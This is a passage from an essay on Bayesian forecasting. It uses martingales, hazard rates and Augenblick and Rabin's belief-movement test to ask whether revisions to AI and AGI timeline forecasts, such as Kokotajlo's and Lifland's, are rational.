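A commenter on the reply proposed a trade to make a guaranteed profit from the drift, but it fails. If Haley's later credence in heads will average 0.52, he would buy a ticket on heads today for 50 cents and, for another 48 cents, the right to receive a ticket on tails after the search. He would then have paid 98 cents for a certain dollar. But Haley thinks today that a tails ticket is worth 50 cents, so she has no reason to sell the right to one for less. Repeated bets against a biased forecaster can still make money on average. The first group in the experiment put 57.7% on coins that had an even chance of landing heads, so anyone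 who regularly bought tails from them at their own prices would pay about 42 cents for tickets worth 50. If an outsider can measure this bias, the person who has it can also measure it and correct for it.

Dorst would answer that Haley cannot be sure which impression she had, any more than she can be sure what the string's hints were. That may be true of a private hunch after seven seconds, but it is less convincing for published forecasts, because forecasters write down what they saw and the number they drew from it, and can compare the two over time. His argument also supports less than it may seem to, because a single ambiguous update can shift the *average* of Haley's later credences without letting her predict with confidence that she will end up near certainty. To get that result, he has to repeat the puzzle many times and let her forget each string afterwards, and he requires only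 that each step improve her accuracy on the question she cares about. He grants that some readers will refuse to call the whole sequence rational.

### Bets on forecasts made at different times

The bettor in the conditioning example could count on his 4 cents because he knew the forecaster's rule in advance and knew that a single sign would arrive. Outsiders seldom know either of these things. Vovk considers a weather forecaster who revises the probabilities for the coming days each morning. Tuesday's forecast shouldn't be expected to follow from Monday's forecast and Monday's rain alone, because new data have come in from weather stations all over the world.

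Vovk proves that this loophole covers any sequence of forecasts, however erratic, and any sequence of outcomes, as long as no forecast gives a possible outcome a probability of zero. There is always some probability model, with additional hidden information, in which each forecast is exactly the right conditional probability and the whole history had some chance of happening. For example, suppose a forecaster jumps from 0.40 to 0.95 overnight. If there was a 1% chance of news that would justify 0.95, and she would have gone to 0.394 without it, her expected forecast was 0.40, and the jump is rational if the news came. The same construction can justify any later jump. A bettor who refuses any risk of loss can therefore never exploit such a forecaster, and the standard betting argument doesn't constrain how her forecasts at different times relate to one another.

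But "some chance" may be very small, so Vovk proposes a test that accepts a little risk. A sceptic starts with $1, buys and sells tickets at the forecaster's current prices, and may never go into debt. If the forecasts really are conditional probabilities, the sceptic's capital is itself a martingale, so his chance of ever multiplying it eightfold is at most one in eight. He would achieve this by spending his $1 on tickets at 0.10 and selling them at 0.80. A single eightfold gain is mildly embarrassing for the forecaster, but a sceptic who turns $1 into $1,000 with a strategy chosen beforehand has discredited her.

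The test needs a long record. Lifland's table of AGI medians has only about ten entries for each man, spread over several years, and a sceptic couldn't trade at a median as he could at a price. A record that short could be evidence against only a forecaster with extreme habits. Vovk's result also weakens the defence. If any series of forecasts could have come from a rational person with the right private information, then being compatible with rationality is very little evidence in a series's favour.

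### What a change of direction can and cannot show

A forecaster accused of backtracking can still cite the theorem to show that a change of direction is not a sign of error. The flawless forecaster who starts at 0.40 has a 42% chance of reversing within two years, and the chance is the same whether or not AGI is coming by 2030. A critic who objects only that the dates moved later and then earlier is objecting to something good forecasters often do.

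The theorem doesn't show that any particular reversal was justified. A forecaster who chose the direction of each revision by tossing a coin would reverse half the time over two years, and those revisions would also average zero. But the coin-tosser doesn't consider how probable the evidence is if the claim is true and how probable it is if the claim is false (0.7 and 0.3 in the example). To defend his April 2026 revision, Kokotajlo has to argue that METR's new measurements were more probable if automated coding was close than if it was far off, and by enough to justify the size of the shift. He would have to make the same argument even if he had not lengthened his timeline in 2025.

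## When revisions in one direction are rational

Yudkowsky has also made a stronger claim than conservation of expected evidence. In a public Facebook post, he wrote that a slightly better Bayesian spends life "watching others slowly update in excruciatingly predictable directions", having made the same updates six years earlier, while following a "random epistemic walk" themselves. In a simple random walk, such as the running score in a game of coin tosses, the next step is as likely to go up as down. Yudkowsky's wording is general, though he was complaining about Metaculus, and one reader took him to mean only that its users should have foreseen recent progress in AI. Other people hold the same ideal. A contributor to the website Edge, for example, wrote that it should be impossible for him to predict how his beliefs on a topic will change.

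By this standard, a forecaster who moves her date later every year has made a mistake, since anyone could have guessed the latest move from the earlier ones. Gregory Lewis, a writer on forecasting, replied that the standard is wrong and that good forecasters often revise in the same direction several times in a row.

### Small steps one way, a rare jump the other

The martingale property allows a rise to be more likely than a fall, as long as the possible fall is proportionally larger. Joe Carlsmith, who has written about AI risk, gives the example of someone who is 99% sure who won an election and is about to open the newspaper. She should expect a 99% chance that her credence will rise by one point and a 1% chance that it will fall by 99 points, so her expected change is zero. If she moved to 100% before reading the newspaper, she would be ignoring the chance that she is wrong.

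Lewis's own example is the French presidential election of 2022. In January of that year, Metaculus gave Emmanuel Macron about a 60% chance of re-election. A forecaster who agrees should expect better evidence later, because polls a week before a vote predict the result better than polls five months before. And since Macron will probably win, the next piece of evidence will probably favour him. Good news might raise the forecast to 63%, and bad news might lower it to 54%. These average 60% only if good news has a probability of two thirds:

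2/3 × 63% + 1/3 × 54% = 60%

By Bayes's rule, good news then has a 70% probability if Macron is going to win and about 62% if he isn't. Each item is weak evidence, and most items point the same way. The forecaster's 60% already accounted for good news being likely, but she still learns something when it comes because it wasn't certain. If three such items arrive and are independent given the result, her forecast has about a 34% chance of moving in the same direction all three times, compared with 25% for a random walk.

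Lewis concludes that, other things being equal, a forecaster above 50% should expect to move up and one below 50% should expect to move down. Carlsmith gives an example, from Katja Grace, in which other things are not equal. A traveller on a river is 80% sure there is a waterfall ahead. She thinks one waterfall in ten is big enough to kill her, so her credence that she will die is 8%. If there is no waterfall, she will see a sign saying so a mile downstream. She therefore has an 80% chance of passing that point without seeing a sign, and her credence in dying will then rise to 10%. Her most likely revision is upward, even though her credence starts well below 50%.

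Carlsmith thinks some reasonable views about AI have this structure. Someone who thinks AGI is likely, but a disaster after AGI is unlikely, may expect to worry more as AGI approaches and less once it has proved safe.

### Deadlines

Questions with a deadline produce the steadiest drift. Lewis mentions forecasts of whether a head of state will die, or a conflict will break out, before a given date. Each day that passes without the event leaves less time for it to happen, so the forecast probability should fall slightly, and it should jump if the event happens.

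The simplest model is a constant *hazard rate*, which means that the event is equally likely to happen in the next moment however long people have already waited. At a rate of 10% a year, the chance that it happens within t years is 1 − e^(−0.1t), which is 63% for ten years. If it hasn't happened after one year, nine years remain and the chance falls to 59%. At the start, then, there is a 90.5% chance that the forecast will fall by about four points over the first year and a 9.5% chance that it will rise by about 37, so the expected change is zero.

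*Somewhat against "just update all the way"*, a post on a forum where people often make Yudkowsky's complaint, describes the same pattern in a rising credence. In its example, someone believes that AI will cause a catastrophe in ten years unless somebody first solves alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. If a solution has a hazard rate of 10% a year, her credence in catastrophe starts at 37%. As long as nobody finds a solution, it rises to 41% after one year, 61% after five and 90% after nine. Onlookers who notice the trend may tell her to go straight to 100%, but that would ignore the chance that somebody will find a solution.

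Onlookers who criticize a series of small revisions in one direction are sometimes right. A person may doubt that AI can be dangerous because of one specific obstacle, and if that obstacle is overcome, she should change her mind completely rather than a little at a time. Outsiders find it hard to tell this case from one where gradual revision is rational, because people rarely publish their full reasoning.

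### An arrival date that keeps slipping

If the hazard rate is a constant 0.1 per year, the mean wait is 10 years and the median wait is 6.9 years (the natural logarithm of 2, divided by 0.1). After a year without arrival, the remaining waits are unchanged, so the mean and median arrival dates both move a year later.

| Years without arrival | Chance of waiting this long | Chance of arrival by year 10 | Median arrival | Mean arrival |
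|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 63% | Year 6.9 | Year 10 |
| 1 | 90% | 59% | Year 7.9 | Year 11 |
| 3 | 74% | 50% | Year 9.9 | Year 13 |
| 5 | 61% | 39% | Year 11.9 | Year 15 |
| 8 | 45% | 18% | Year 14.9 | Year 18 |

A forecaster who publishes once a year and knows the hazard rate exactly has a 61% chance of announcing five delays in a row. Her readers would see her predict "seven more years" every time and would probably stop listening, although she has made no mistake.

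Her mean date moves later in most years but is still fair on average. After one year it is 11 with probability 0.905. With probability 0.095 the event has already happened, on average 0.49 years after the start. The two cases average 10:

0.905 × 11 + 0.095 × 0.49 ≈ 10

Her median does not balance in this way because the martingale property doesn't cover it. After a year, it will be 7.9 if the event hasn't happened and about 0.49 if it has. Weighted by probability, these average 7.2 rather than 6.9. The property does cover the probability of arrival by any fixed date. For example, the chance of arrival by year 6.9 is 50% today. A quiet year lowers it to 45% and an arrival raises it to 100%, and the weighted average is still 50%. Because a quiet year leaves the chance by year 6.9 below 50%, it moves her median later.

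The total drift she should expect in her median is her current mean minus her current median. When the event happens, her median becomes the actual date, and the average of the possible dates, weighted by her own probabilities, is her current mean. The expected drift is 3.1 years here, and about five years for a forecaster with a median in 2029 and a mean of 2034.

Critics who check a forecaster's medians against outcomes need a test designed for medians. *Testing Forecast Rationality for Measures of Central Tendency* (2019) sets out different tests for means and medians. The errors of good mean forecasts average zero. With good median forecasts, the outcome should come later than the forecast about half the time, and the size of the errors doesn't matter. Averaging the errors of a forecaster's medians could therefore make her look biased when she isn't.

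Nobody knows the hazard rate of AGI. Epoch AI's *grokking semi informative priors* explains a method that starts from past failures. The method can count each calendar year since the 1956 Dartmouth Conference, when people arguably began trying seriously to build AGI, as a failed trial. There had been 65 by 2021, and each one lowers the estimated chance of success in the next year. A forecaster who reasons like this should expect her date to slip by more than a year for each year that passes without AGI. For example, if she thinks the hazard rate is equally likely to be 20% or 5%, her median date starts about six and a half years away, and one year without AGI moves it about 1.4 years later, because that year is also evidence for the lower rate.

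These models assume that nothing visible happens until the event itself, but AI forecasters can watch progress along the way, much as a passenger can follow an approaching train on a map. If the train is on schedule, she has no reason to change her estimate of when it will arrive. Kokotajlo's median stayed at 2027 from late 2022 until January 2025, whereas a constant hazard rate would have pushed it back by about two years. In February 2024, according to the AI Futures Project, he wrote that he expected to need his money within about three years because he put a 50% chance on AGI arriving by then.

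The passage of time without advanced AI never justifies an earlier date, so a forecaster who repeatedly moves the date earlier needs new evidence or new reasoning. The direction of the next revision can still be predictable. A commenter on *Somewhat against "just update all the way"* had moved his median from about 2050 to between 2030 and 2035. He initially saw a 30% chance that language models would stop improving as developers made them larger. He therefore thought the next model would probably continue the trend and shorten his timeline a little, while a break in the trend would have lengthened it by more. But he says one of his biggest changes came when he stopped relying on Metaculus and on what AI researchers said and formed his own view, which he might have done sooner.

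### Looking back from a known outcome

Hindsight can also make revisions look predictable, as with the forecaster who started at 40%. One reader of Lewis's argument gave the example of an unusually effective vaccine. Any sensible estimate before the trials is too low, so successive studies push it up. Nobody could have predicted those rises, because the vaccine might have been unusually poor.

*Posterior Probabilities* (2022) proves a strong version of this point. For any threshold, such as 70%, someone who knows the truth will give the forecaster at least as high a chance of ending with a credence in the truth above that threshold as she gives herself. The forecaster who starts at 40% on AGI by 2030 and will see two yearly signs gives herself a 25% chance of ending at 78%. Someone who knows that AGI will arrive by 2030 would put that chance at 49%.

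The same problem arises with share prices. Lewellen and Shanken, in *Learning, Asset-Pricing Tests, and Market Efficiency* (2002), consider investors who don't know a company's average dividend and have to estimate it from past payments. In their simplest case, the price is the estimated dividend divided by the interest rate. If the true average is 5 cents but the first nine dividends averaged 6 cents, then at an interest rate of 5% the share costs $1.20, although it is worth $1. The next dividend will be 5 cents on average, which would lower the estimate to 5.9 cents and the price to $1.18. An observer who knows the true average therefore expects the price to fall by 2 cents, while the investors expect no change.

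Even though the investors used every dividend correctly, a researcher who later studies these prices will tend to find that high prices came before low returns, which looks like overreaction. The investors may know that this pattern exists, but they can't profit from it because they don't know whether today's price is too high or too low.

Yudkowsky's claim that the revisions were "excruciatingly predictable" therefore needs evidence from before the event. It isn't enough to show that people later moved towards the truth, or to feel that one got there first. Lewis points out that a merely overconfident forecaster would also see the crowd move towards him most of the time.

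### Can a rise be certain?

The newspaper reader was 99% sure that her credence would rise. Alexander Pruss (2023), in *Predictability of future credence changes*, proves that she could never be completely sure if she updates at separate moments, such as once a month or even once an hour. If her present credence is r and she is certain to go above r eventually, she could decide to stop at the first update that takes her above r. By a theorem of Doob's, choosing when to stop can't change the average of a martingale such as her credence, so her credence when she stops must average r. But her credence would be above r whenever she stopped, so its average would also have to be above r, which is a contradiction. The same argument shows that she can't be certain her credence will fall.

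The philosopher Alan Hájek's Cable Guy puzzle looks like a counterexample. A technician will come after 8 am and before 4 pm, and the customer has no idea when, so she gives the morning and the afternoon 50% each. However early he comes, there will be some time after 8 am when he hasn't come yet. By then she will have ruled out part of the morning and none of the afternoon, so her credence in "morning" will be below 50%. She knows at 8 am that this will happen, so should she bet on the afternoon then?

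Kierland, Monton and Ruhmkorff (2008), in *Avoiding Certain Frustration, Reflection, and the Cable Guy Paradox*, show that the average of her possible later credences still equals her current credence of 0.5. By 10 am there is a 25% chance that the technician has come, and her credence in "morning" is then 1. Otherwise, two of the remaining six hours are in the morning, and her credence is 1/3. The average is 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 1/3 = 0.5, and it is 0.5 for every other time too.

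Pruss's proof doesn't apply to her because she updates continuously. For any moment after eight o'clock when her credence is below 50%, there is an earlier moment after eight when it was also below 50%, so she has no first update at which to stop.

Kierland and colleagues think the deeper reason she shouldn't change her credence is that she isn't certain to reach any particular lower credence. She has a 98% chance of falling to 49%, which takes about nine and a half minutes, and a 75% chance of falling to a third. If God told her that she would at some point hold a credence of exactly 40%, she should adopt 40% at once, even without knowing when she would reach it. But if she knows only that her credence will fall by an unknown amount, any cut she makes now could be far too large.

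In another version of the puzzle, the technician might also come slightly before eight, which makes the morning the better bet. Even so, anyone who bets on the morning is almost certain to regret it for at least a moment.

### How far a credence may be expected to move

Pruss's reasoning also limits the size of a predictable rise. If a forecaster stops when her credence reaches x times its present value, her expected final credence can equal today's only if her chance of reaching that level is at most 1/x. Carlsmith uses this as a rule that nobody should think their credence is more than 50% likely to double, or more than 10% likely to grow tenfold.

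He came to think that one of his own forecasts was too low for a similar reason. In a report on AI risk, he had put 5% on an existential catastrophe from AI by 2070 and 65% on the relevant AI systems arriving by then. This implied a risk of less than 8% if those systems arrived, but he realized he would expect to be much more frightened than that when he faced them. If he had expected to be at 30%, for example, his forecast should already have been at least 0.65 × 30%, or about 20%. His mistake was that the average of his expected future credences was higher than his present one, which is different from merely expecting to move up.

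The same rule makes Kokotajlo's repeated revisions toward earlier dates less surprising. In 2018 he gave human-level machine intelligence a 30% chance by 2040. By the end of 2022 his median for AGI was 2027, so his probability for AGI by 2040 was above 50%, perhaps around 75%. A flawless forecaster who starts at 30% can have up to a 40% chance of reaching 75% at some point. Human-level machine intelligence and AGI are somewhat different milestones, but a change of more than forty years in the median is compatible with an ordinary change in credence.

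### A one-way record is still some evidence

In a reply to Lewis, one commenter accepted the mathematics but thought Yudkowsky was still partly right. Some forecasters update too slowly, and this seems to be common. They are more likely to produce one-way records, so such a record is evidence of slow updating. The commenter guessed that the Metaculus record was twice as likely if the forecasters were updating too slowly, but called the number made up. With that ratio, someone who initially saw a 50% chance that the forecasters were too slow would raise it to 67%, and someone who started at one in three would raise it to 50%.

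The ratio of later to earlier revisions should depend on the question. If an event has a constant hazard rate of 10% a year, even a perfect forecaster moves her date later in nine years out of ten. A forecaster who updates too slowly could hardly do so more often, so critics can learn almost nothing from the direction of the revisions. A long run of revisions in one direction is better evidence of slow updating when the passage of time alone shouldn't change the forecast.

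Lewis guesses that weaker forecasters more often err the other way, overconfident and moving too far on recent news. He would check this against forecasters' records across many questions. If a forecaster is too cautious, events she gives an 80% chance will happen more than 80% of the time. If slow updating is the cause, her later forecasts on each question should show more of this caution than her first ones.

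A steady trend can also occur because the forecaster has counted the same evidence several times. A commenter on *Somewhat against "just update all the way"* imagines someone who hears one acquaintance after another announce a new belief about a technical subject. Each announcement justifies a small update, but the same few facts may have persuaded all the acquaintances, and someone who treats them as independent will probably update too far. She should then move part of the way back, because following the trend to its apparent end would take her further from the truth.

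## How much back-and-forth is too much

A forecaster can reverse direction, or keep moving in the same direction, without making a mistake. The total size of her revisions is a better guide to her judgment than their direction. If new evidence keeps changing her mind by large amounts, she should be learning a lot and so, on average, becoming more certain. A forecaster who swings between 30% and 70% for years and ends as unsure as she began is probably reacting to noise.

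Augenblick and Rabin turned this idea into a test in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (2019). A critic can apply it with only the series of probabilities, without knowing what evidence the forecaster saw or what she should have concluded from it.

### Movement and uncertainty

Write p₀, p₁, p₂ and so on for a forecaster's successive credences in one claim, ending with p_T. Her belief *movement* is the sum of the squared changes:

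movement = (p₁ − p₀)² + (p₂ − p₁)² + … + (p_T − p_{T−1})²

Her *uncertainty* at any moment is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at a credence of 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. Her *uncertainty reduction* is the difference between the start and the end:

uncertainty reduction = p₀(1 − p₀) − p_T(1 − p_T)

If her credences are coherent and she updates by Bayes's rule, her expected movement equals her expected uncertainty reduction. This is true over any period and for any kind of evidence. The proof starts with a single revision from p to q. Multiplying out the brackets gives

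(q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)] = (2p − 1)(p − q)

The forecaster already knows 2p − 1 before the revision, and by the martingale property the expected value of p − q is zero. Movement therefore equals uncertainty reduction on average for each revision, and also for the sum of any number of revisions.

If she eventually learns the truth, her uncertainty falls to zero. Her expected movement over the whole period is then p₀(1 − p₀), which is never more than 0.25. Augenblick and Rabin illustrate this with someone who watches two tosses of a fair coin and starts with a 25% credence that both will land heads:

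| Tosses | Credence in two heads | Movement |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | 25% → 50% → 100% | 5/16 |
| Heads, tails | 25% → 50% → 0% | 5/16 |
| Tails, heads | 25% → 0% → 0% | 1/16 |
| Tails, tails | 25% → 0% → 0% | 1/16 |

The four cases are equally likely, so the average is 3/16, which is also 0.25 × 0.75.

Movement and the fall in uncertainty are rarely equal in any one history. The flawless forecaster who started at 40% on AGI by 2030 should expect a movement of 0.065 over two years. If she sees a fast sign and then a slow one, she moves by 0.087 and her uncertainty does not fall. If she sees two slow signs, she moves by only 0.044 and her uncertainty falls by 0.143.

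The changes need to be squared before they are added, because otherwise a rational forecaster who revises in very small steps could build up an arbitrarily large total before learning the answer. With squaring, one ten-point revision counts for 0.01, and ten one-point revisions together count for 0.001.

### One forecaster's record

Movement can't be negative, so a forecaster whose expected movement is small will rarely move a lot. If she starts at 50%, the chance that her movement totals 5 or more is at most 5%, because a higher chance would by itself push the average above 0.25. Augenblick and Rabin lower this threshold from 5 to 2.69 by also using a limit on how widely the total can vary. A more complicated proof lowers it to 2.07, and their numerical work suggests that the true value is about 1.31.

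Suppose a forecaster keeps moving between 50% and 30%. Each move in either direction adds 0.2², or 0.04.

| Threshold for rejecting rationality at 95% confidence | Moves between 50% and 30% | Moves between 50% and 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 2.69 (proven) | About 67 | About 17 |
| 2.07 (proven, by a longer argument) | About 52 | About 13 |
| 1.31 (numerical estimate) | About 33 | About 8 |

A forecaster who publishes four times a year would need more than eight years to make 33 moves and almost seventeen to make 67, and few readers would wait that long before calling her erratic.

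The thresholds are high because they cover every kind of evidence, including the most volatile. A critic who knows what kind of evidence the forecaster saw can use a lower threshold. For a long series of independent signals that are each right three times out of four, it is about 0.65, or about sixteen moves between 50% and 30%. But nobody can describe the evidence about AGI that precisely.

Augenblick and Rabin also imagine Abigail, who gives the Republicans a 35% chance of winning the next presidential election. Two shocking revelations move her to 54% and then 78%, and an economic forecast brings her down to 44%. Her movement is already 0.21, nearly all of the 0.23 she should have expected by the time the result is known, and she is less certain than when she started. But the proven threshold for someone who starts at 35% is about 2.6, so her movement is far too small to reject the hypothesis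 that she is rational.

Too little movement in a single record is never enough to show that a forecaster is irrational. Suppose a politician has a 50% chance of getting through a campaign without a gaffe that would cost him the election. If he makes none, a rational observer's credence that he will get through rises from 50% to 100% in tiny steps. If it rises in fifty steps of one point, the movement, measured as the sum of the squared changes, is only 0.005, far below the expected 0.25. The campaigns in which he does make a gaffe, and her credence drops to zero, bring up the average. Someone too stubborn to react properly to news may have a record that looks just like hers.

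### Three large sets of forecasts

With many forecasts, the test is much stronger. A researcher can subtract uncertainty reduction from movement for each revision and check whether the average difference is zero. Augenblick and Rabin recommend this only when total movement is at least 3, because a large sample of tiny revisions can make rational forecasters look irrational. They also report the ratio of total movement to total uncertainty reduction, which should be 1. A ratio of 1.2 means that people moved 20% more than their gain in certainty justified.

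Their working paper applies the test to individual forecasters, to an algorithm and to a betting market. Augenblick and Rabin (2021) published the study in *The Quarterly Journal of Economics*, again with data of all three kinds. The working paper's results are:

| Source | Subject | Belief observations | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,408 volunteer forecasters | 291 geopolitical events, 2011–2014 | 593,218 | 1.20 |
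| FanGraphs, a baseball statistics website | 11,753 games, 2006–2010 | 926,083 | 0.93 |
| Betfair, a betting exchange | 286,257 sports contests, 2006–2014 | 7,422,530 | 1.05 |

The volunteers were paid for taking part but not for accuracy, and the organizers encouraged them to keep updating. About 64% of them moved their forecasts too much. The tendency was fairly stable. Among people who made more forecasts than average, excess movement in the first half of a year correlated at 0.71 with excess movement in the second half. Careless reporting could also produce excess movement, but the errors would have to be implausibly large, with a standard deviation of 13 percentage points for a forecaster at 50%.

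This is good evidence that forecasters as a group move too much, but weak evidence that any particular forecaster does. A 20% excess is tiny compared with the thresholds for a single record. From a starting credence of 50%, it would raise expected movement from 0.25 to 0.30.

FanGraphs estimates each team's chance of winning from what happened in similar situations in past games. One home run in 2008 raised the San Diego Padres' estimated chance from 26.8% to 59.6%. Overall, FanGraphs' probabilities moved slightly too little, possibly because the game had changed. If leads were safer than in the past decade, FanGraphs would have underestimated leading teams' chances, and their wins would have removed more uncertainty than the movement in its probabilities justified.

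Betfair's prices came closest to the rational ratio of 1, with a ratio of 1.05, or 1.01 without very small bets. But an average close to 1 can hide mistakes that cancel out. Augenblick and Rabin say the prices overreacted early in the games and underreacted later. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found a related pattern in an experiment and in betting and financial markets: people make too much of weak evidence and too little of strong evidence.

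### Mistakes that leave the ratio unchanged

A high ratio alone doesn't show what caused it. Bayes's rule multiplies a forecaster's old odds by the strength of the new evidence. Augenblick and Rabin simulated biased forecasters by raising one of these two factors to a power, where a power of 1 means no bias.

| Bias | Power | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Overreacting to new evidence | 1.25 on the evidence | 1.27 |
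| Underreacting to new evidence | 0.75 on the evidence | 0.73 |
| Neglecting one's earlier view | 0.75 on the old odds | 2.44 |
| Exaggerating one's earlier view | 1.25 on the old odds | 0.90 |

A forecaster who partly forgets what she knew before each revision therefore produces far more excess movement than one who exaggerates each piece of news to a similar degree. A critic who sees only a forecaster's probabilities could easily mistake one error for the other.

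Some serious errors hardly affect the ratio. A forecaster who never looks at a whole class of evidence will pass, because her revisions are the right ones for someone who didn't have that evidence. A bad starting point is also hard to detect. In simulations of people who started at 60% when they should have started at 50%, the test rejected rationality about 5% of the time, roughly as often as it wrongly rejects rational forecasters. Someone whose first AI timeline was badly wrong but who responded sensibly to later evidence would usually pass.

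The test still works when a forecaster publishes only every few months. If she reports every third month, her forecasts look like those of someone who receives three months of evidence at once, so her expected movement still equals her expected uncertainty reduction.

The test can't detect excess movement in a revision that starts at exactly 50%. At that point 2p − 1 is zero, so movement equals uncertainty reduction whatever the next credence is. A forecaster who always went from 50% to 75% would violate the martingale property every time and still have a ratio of 1. This is a problem for checking AI timelines because most forecasters publish medians. A critic who tracks the chance of arrival by the median date starts at 50%, and so can learn nothing about excess movement from the first revision.

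### Why dates alone are not enough

AI forecasters mostly publish dates instead of probabilities, and the limits on how much probabilities should move don't apply to dates. Augenblick and Rabin prove that for any series of expected values, however erratic, some kind of evidence would lead a rational person to produce exactly that series almost every time.

Their example is a series that bounces between 0.01 and 0.99 a hundred times. If the numbers are probabilities, a rational person would almost never produce it. But if they are expected values of something that could turn out to be ten billion or minus ten billion, each bounce could be nearly certain, balanced by a tiny chance of a huge change in the other direction. Nobody can tell whether a bounce is large without knowing the range of possible outcomes.

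Similarly, a forecaster whose mean date is 2036 could be 99% sure that she will soon move it to 2034. She would only need to see a 1% chance of news that would push it back to 2234:

0.99 × 2034 + 0.01 × 2234 = 2036

In the proof, the possible values can be as high or as low as necessary, but AGI can't arrive in the past, and this limits how often a mean date can move later. Carlsmith's rule about credences that double applies here too, because an expected wait can't be negative. If a forecaster in 2026 has a mean of 2036, the chance that it will ever reach 2038 is at most 10/12. She could move from 2036 to 2038 and back repeatedly, but the chance of her making the move to 2038 seventeen times is below 5%. A series of mean dates can therefore be evidence of irrationality, but only if it is extraordinarily long.

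A critic can judge revisions better if the forecaster also publishes her spread. The movement of her mean is the sum of its squared revisions, and the expected movement equals the expected reduction in her variance. If her standard deviation is eight years, her variance is 64, so she should expect movement of 64 squared years by the time the milestone arrives, including the final jump from her last mean to the actual date. A two-year revision adds 4, so sixteen of them would reach that total. If her standard deviation is three years, her variance is only 9, and two such revisions add 8, nearly all the movement she should expect.

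Exceeding the expected total doesn't prove that a forecaster is updating badly. By the argument that gave the threshold of 5 for probabilities, a forecaster who updates correctly has at most a 5% chance of total movement of twenty times the initial variance. If the initial standard deviation is eight years, reaching that level would take 320 two-year revisions.

Lifland's August 2026 forecast for the Automated Coder has three published percentiles, which run from 2027 to 2070. Any distribution with those percentiles has a standard deviation of at least about twelve years, so he could revise his mean by two years some thirty-five times without moving it too much. The standard deviation could be much higher, since the last tenth of his probability could lie anywhere after 2070. To show that he revises too much, a critic would need an upper limit on his spread, and three percentiles don't provide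 one.

He and Kokotajlo also publish medians, which can jump when beliefs barely change. For example, a forecaster who puts 51% on 2028 and 49% on 2045 has a median of 2028. If she shifts two percentage points from 2028 to 2045, her median moves seventeen years, but her belief movement is only 0.0004.

Full distributions would solve this problem. A critic could treat each possible year as a separate claim and add up the results, because the total expected movement across all years equals the total expected reduction in uncertainty. For the forecaster in the invented table who put 25% on 2027, the total expected movement would be 0.85. *Calibrated Probability Forecast Sequences and Measure-Valued Martingales* (2026) proposes a more general test for forecasters who repeatedly revise a full distribution, based on the martingale property of a well-calibrated series of distributions. Such a test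 needs many outcomes, though, and AGI will arrive at most once.

### When a later date brings more doubt

Uncertainty should fall on average as evidence comes in, but it can rise after a particular revision. A reader asked AI Futures Project whether another year of data should make its forecast for the Automated Coder less uncertain. The group replied that it should in expectation, "or else we're messing something up", but that the uncertainty could easily grow if its timelines got longer. In the group's model, computing power and research staff grow more slowly in later years, so a delay spreads the possible dates further apart.

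The forecaster who thought AGI's hazard rate was equally likely to be 20% or 5% a year starts with a standard deviation of 16.4 years. After a year without AGI, the lower rate looks more likely and her standard deviation rises to 16.8 years. Averaged over both outcomes, her variance still falls, because there was an 11% chance that AGI would arrive during the year and leave her with no uncertainty. So it isn't a sign of bad forecasting if a group moves its date later and becomes less sure of it.

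### How much to move in a week

Thomas Kwa argues in *You should update by +-1% on AI doom surprisingly frequently* that it is normal for someone's view of AI risk to change from one week to the next. Suppose a person gives AI a 50% chance of destroying humanity and revises this in steps of one percentage point until she knows the answer. Each step adds 0.01², or 0.0001, to the sum of her squared changes. The expected total is 0.25, so she should expect 2,500 steps. If the evidence arrives evenly over ten years, that is between four and five steps a week.

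Kwa expects fewer steps in practice, because much of the movement will come from a few big events. He estimates that an ideal market's probability would move by at least one point in about half of all weeks. He compares this with the stock market, where a 1% move in a week is common and a 10% move happens only a couple of times in a decade.

The estimate depends heavily on the size of the steps. If each step is ten points, the expected number of steps drops from 2,500 to 25. A reader named Lawrence went further, with a case in which a catastrophe has a 50% chance of happening without warning at some random time in the next ten years. The person's credence then falls by only about a tenth of a point in most weeks, and she has an even chance of never revising it by more than one point in a week. Her expected movement is still 0.25, but nearly all of it comes from the possible jump to 100%.

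Kwa and Lawrence agreed that both patterns can be rational, though they thought Lawrence's case rarely describes a well-informed person. AI researchers get warnings, such as test results for new models and what users discover after a release, which makes Kwa's picture more realistic. But "half of all weeks" is a guess, because nobody has measured how much of the evidence about AI risk comes as small news and how much as large shocks.

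Kwa doesn't recommend trying to revise more often. He thinks people should consider the question directly rather than focus on individual news articles. One commenter noticed his probability moving by five points every one to three weeks and concluded that he was updating too much. At one move every two weeks, his total movement would reach an expected movement of 0.25 in less than four years. The commenter suspected that most of the changes came from thinking further about what he already knew.

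### The AI Futures record

The history of Kokotajlo's and Lifland's AGI forecasts gives medians rather than a series of probabilities, so a critic has to guess at the probabilities. For example, Kokotajlo's medians suggest that his credence in AGI arriving by the end of 2030 was above 50% in April 2025, close to 50% in January 2026 and higher again afterwards.

Suppose his probability fell from 80% to 50% and then returned to 80%. His movement would be 0.18, slightly more than the 0.16 he should have expected over the entire life of the question, and his uncertainty would not have fallen at all. But for someone who starts at 80%, the proven threshold for concluding that his updates were irrational is about 2.2. Even on these unfavourable guesses, the reversal that newspapers and readers noticed is less than a tenth of that.

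His longer record also offers little support for his critics' case. His AGI median changed nine times between 2018 and April 2026. For a claim that started at 50%, nine revisions would have to average about 38 percentage points to reach even the lower threshold of 1.31.

With every update, the group could make its record easier to test by publishing each forecaster's probability that each milestone will be reached by a few fixed dates. The resulting series of probabilities would not be independent, because one new METR measurement can move a forecaster's probabilities for the Automated Coder, the Superhuman AI Researcher and AGI on the same day. Twenty such series would therefore contain much less evidence about the forecaster than twenty unrelated questions.

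## Anchoring on a past projection, and how it differs from using what one already knew

A forecaster can also revise too little. If she starts from the number she published last time and asks how far the latest news should move it, she may stop too close to that number. Psychologists call this *anchoring*. But her last forecast also sums up much of what she knew when she made it, so it should have some influence on the next one.

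### The wheel of fortune

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described anchoring in 1974, arguing that people often estimate a quantity by adjusting from a starting value and usually adjust too little. *Are quality assessments in science affected by anchoring effects?* recounts their best-known experiment. Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of each participant to get a number between 0 and 100. The participant said whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 among people whose wheel stopped at 10, and 45 among those whose wheel stopped at 65.

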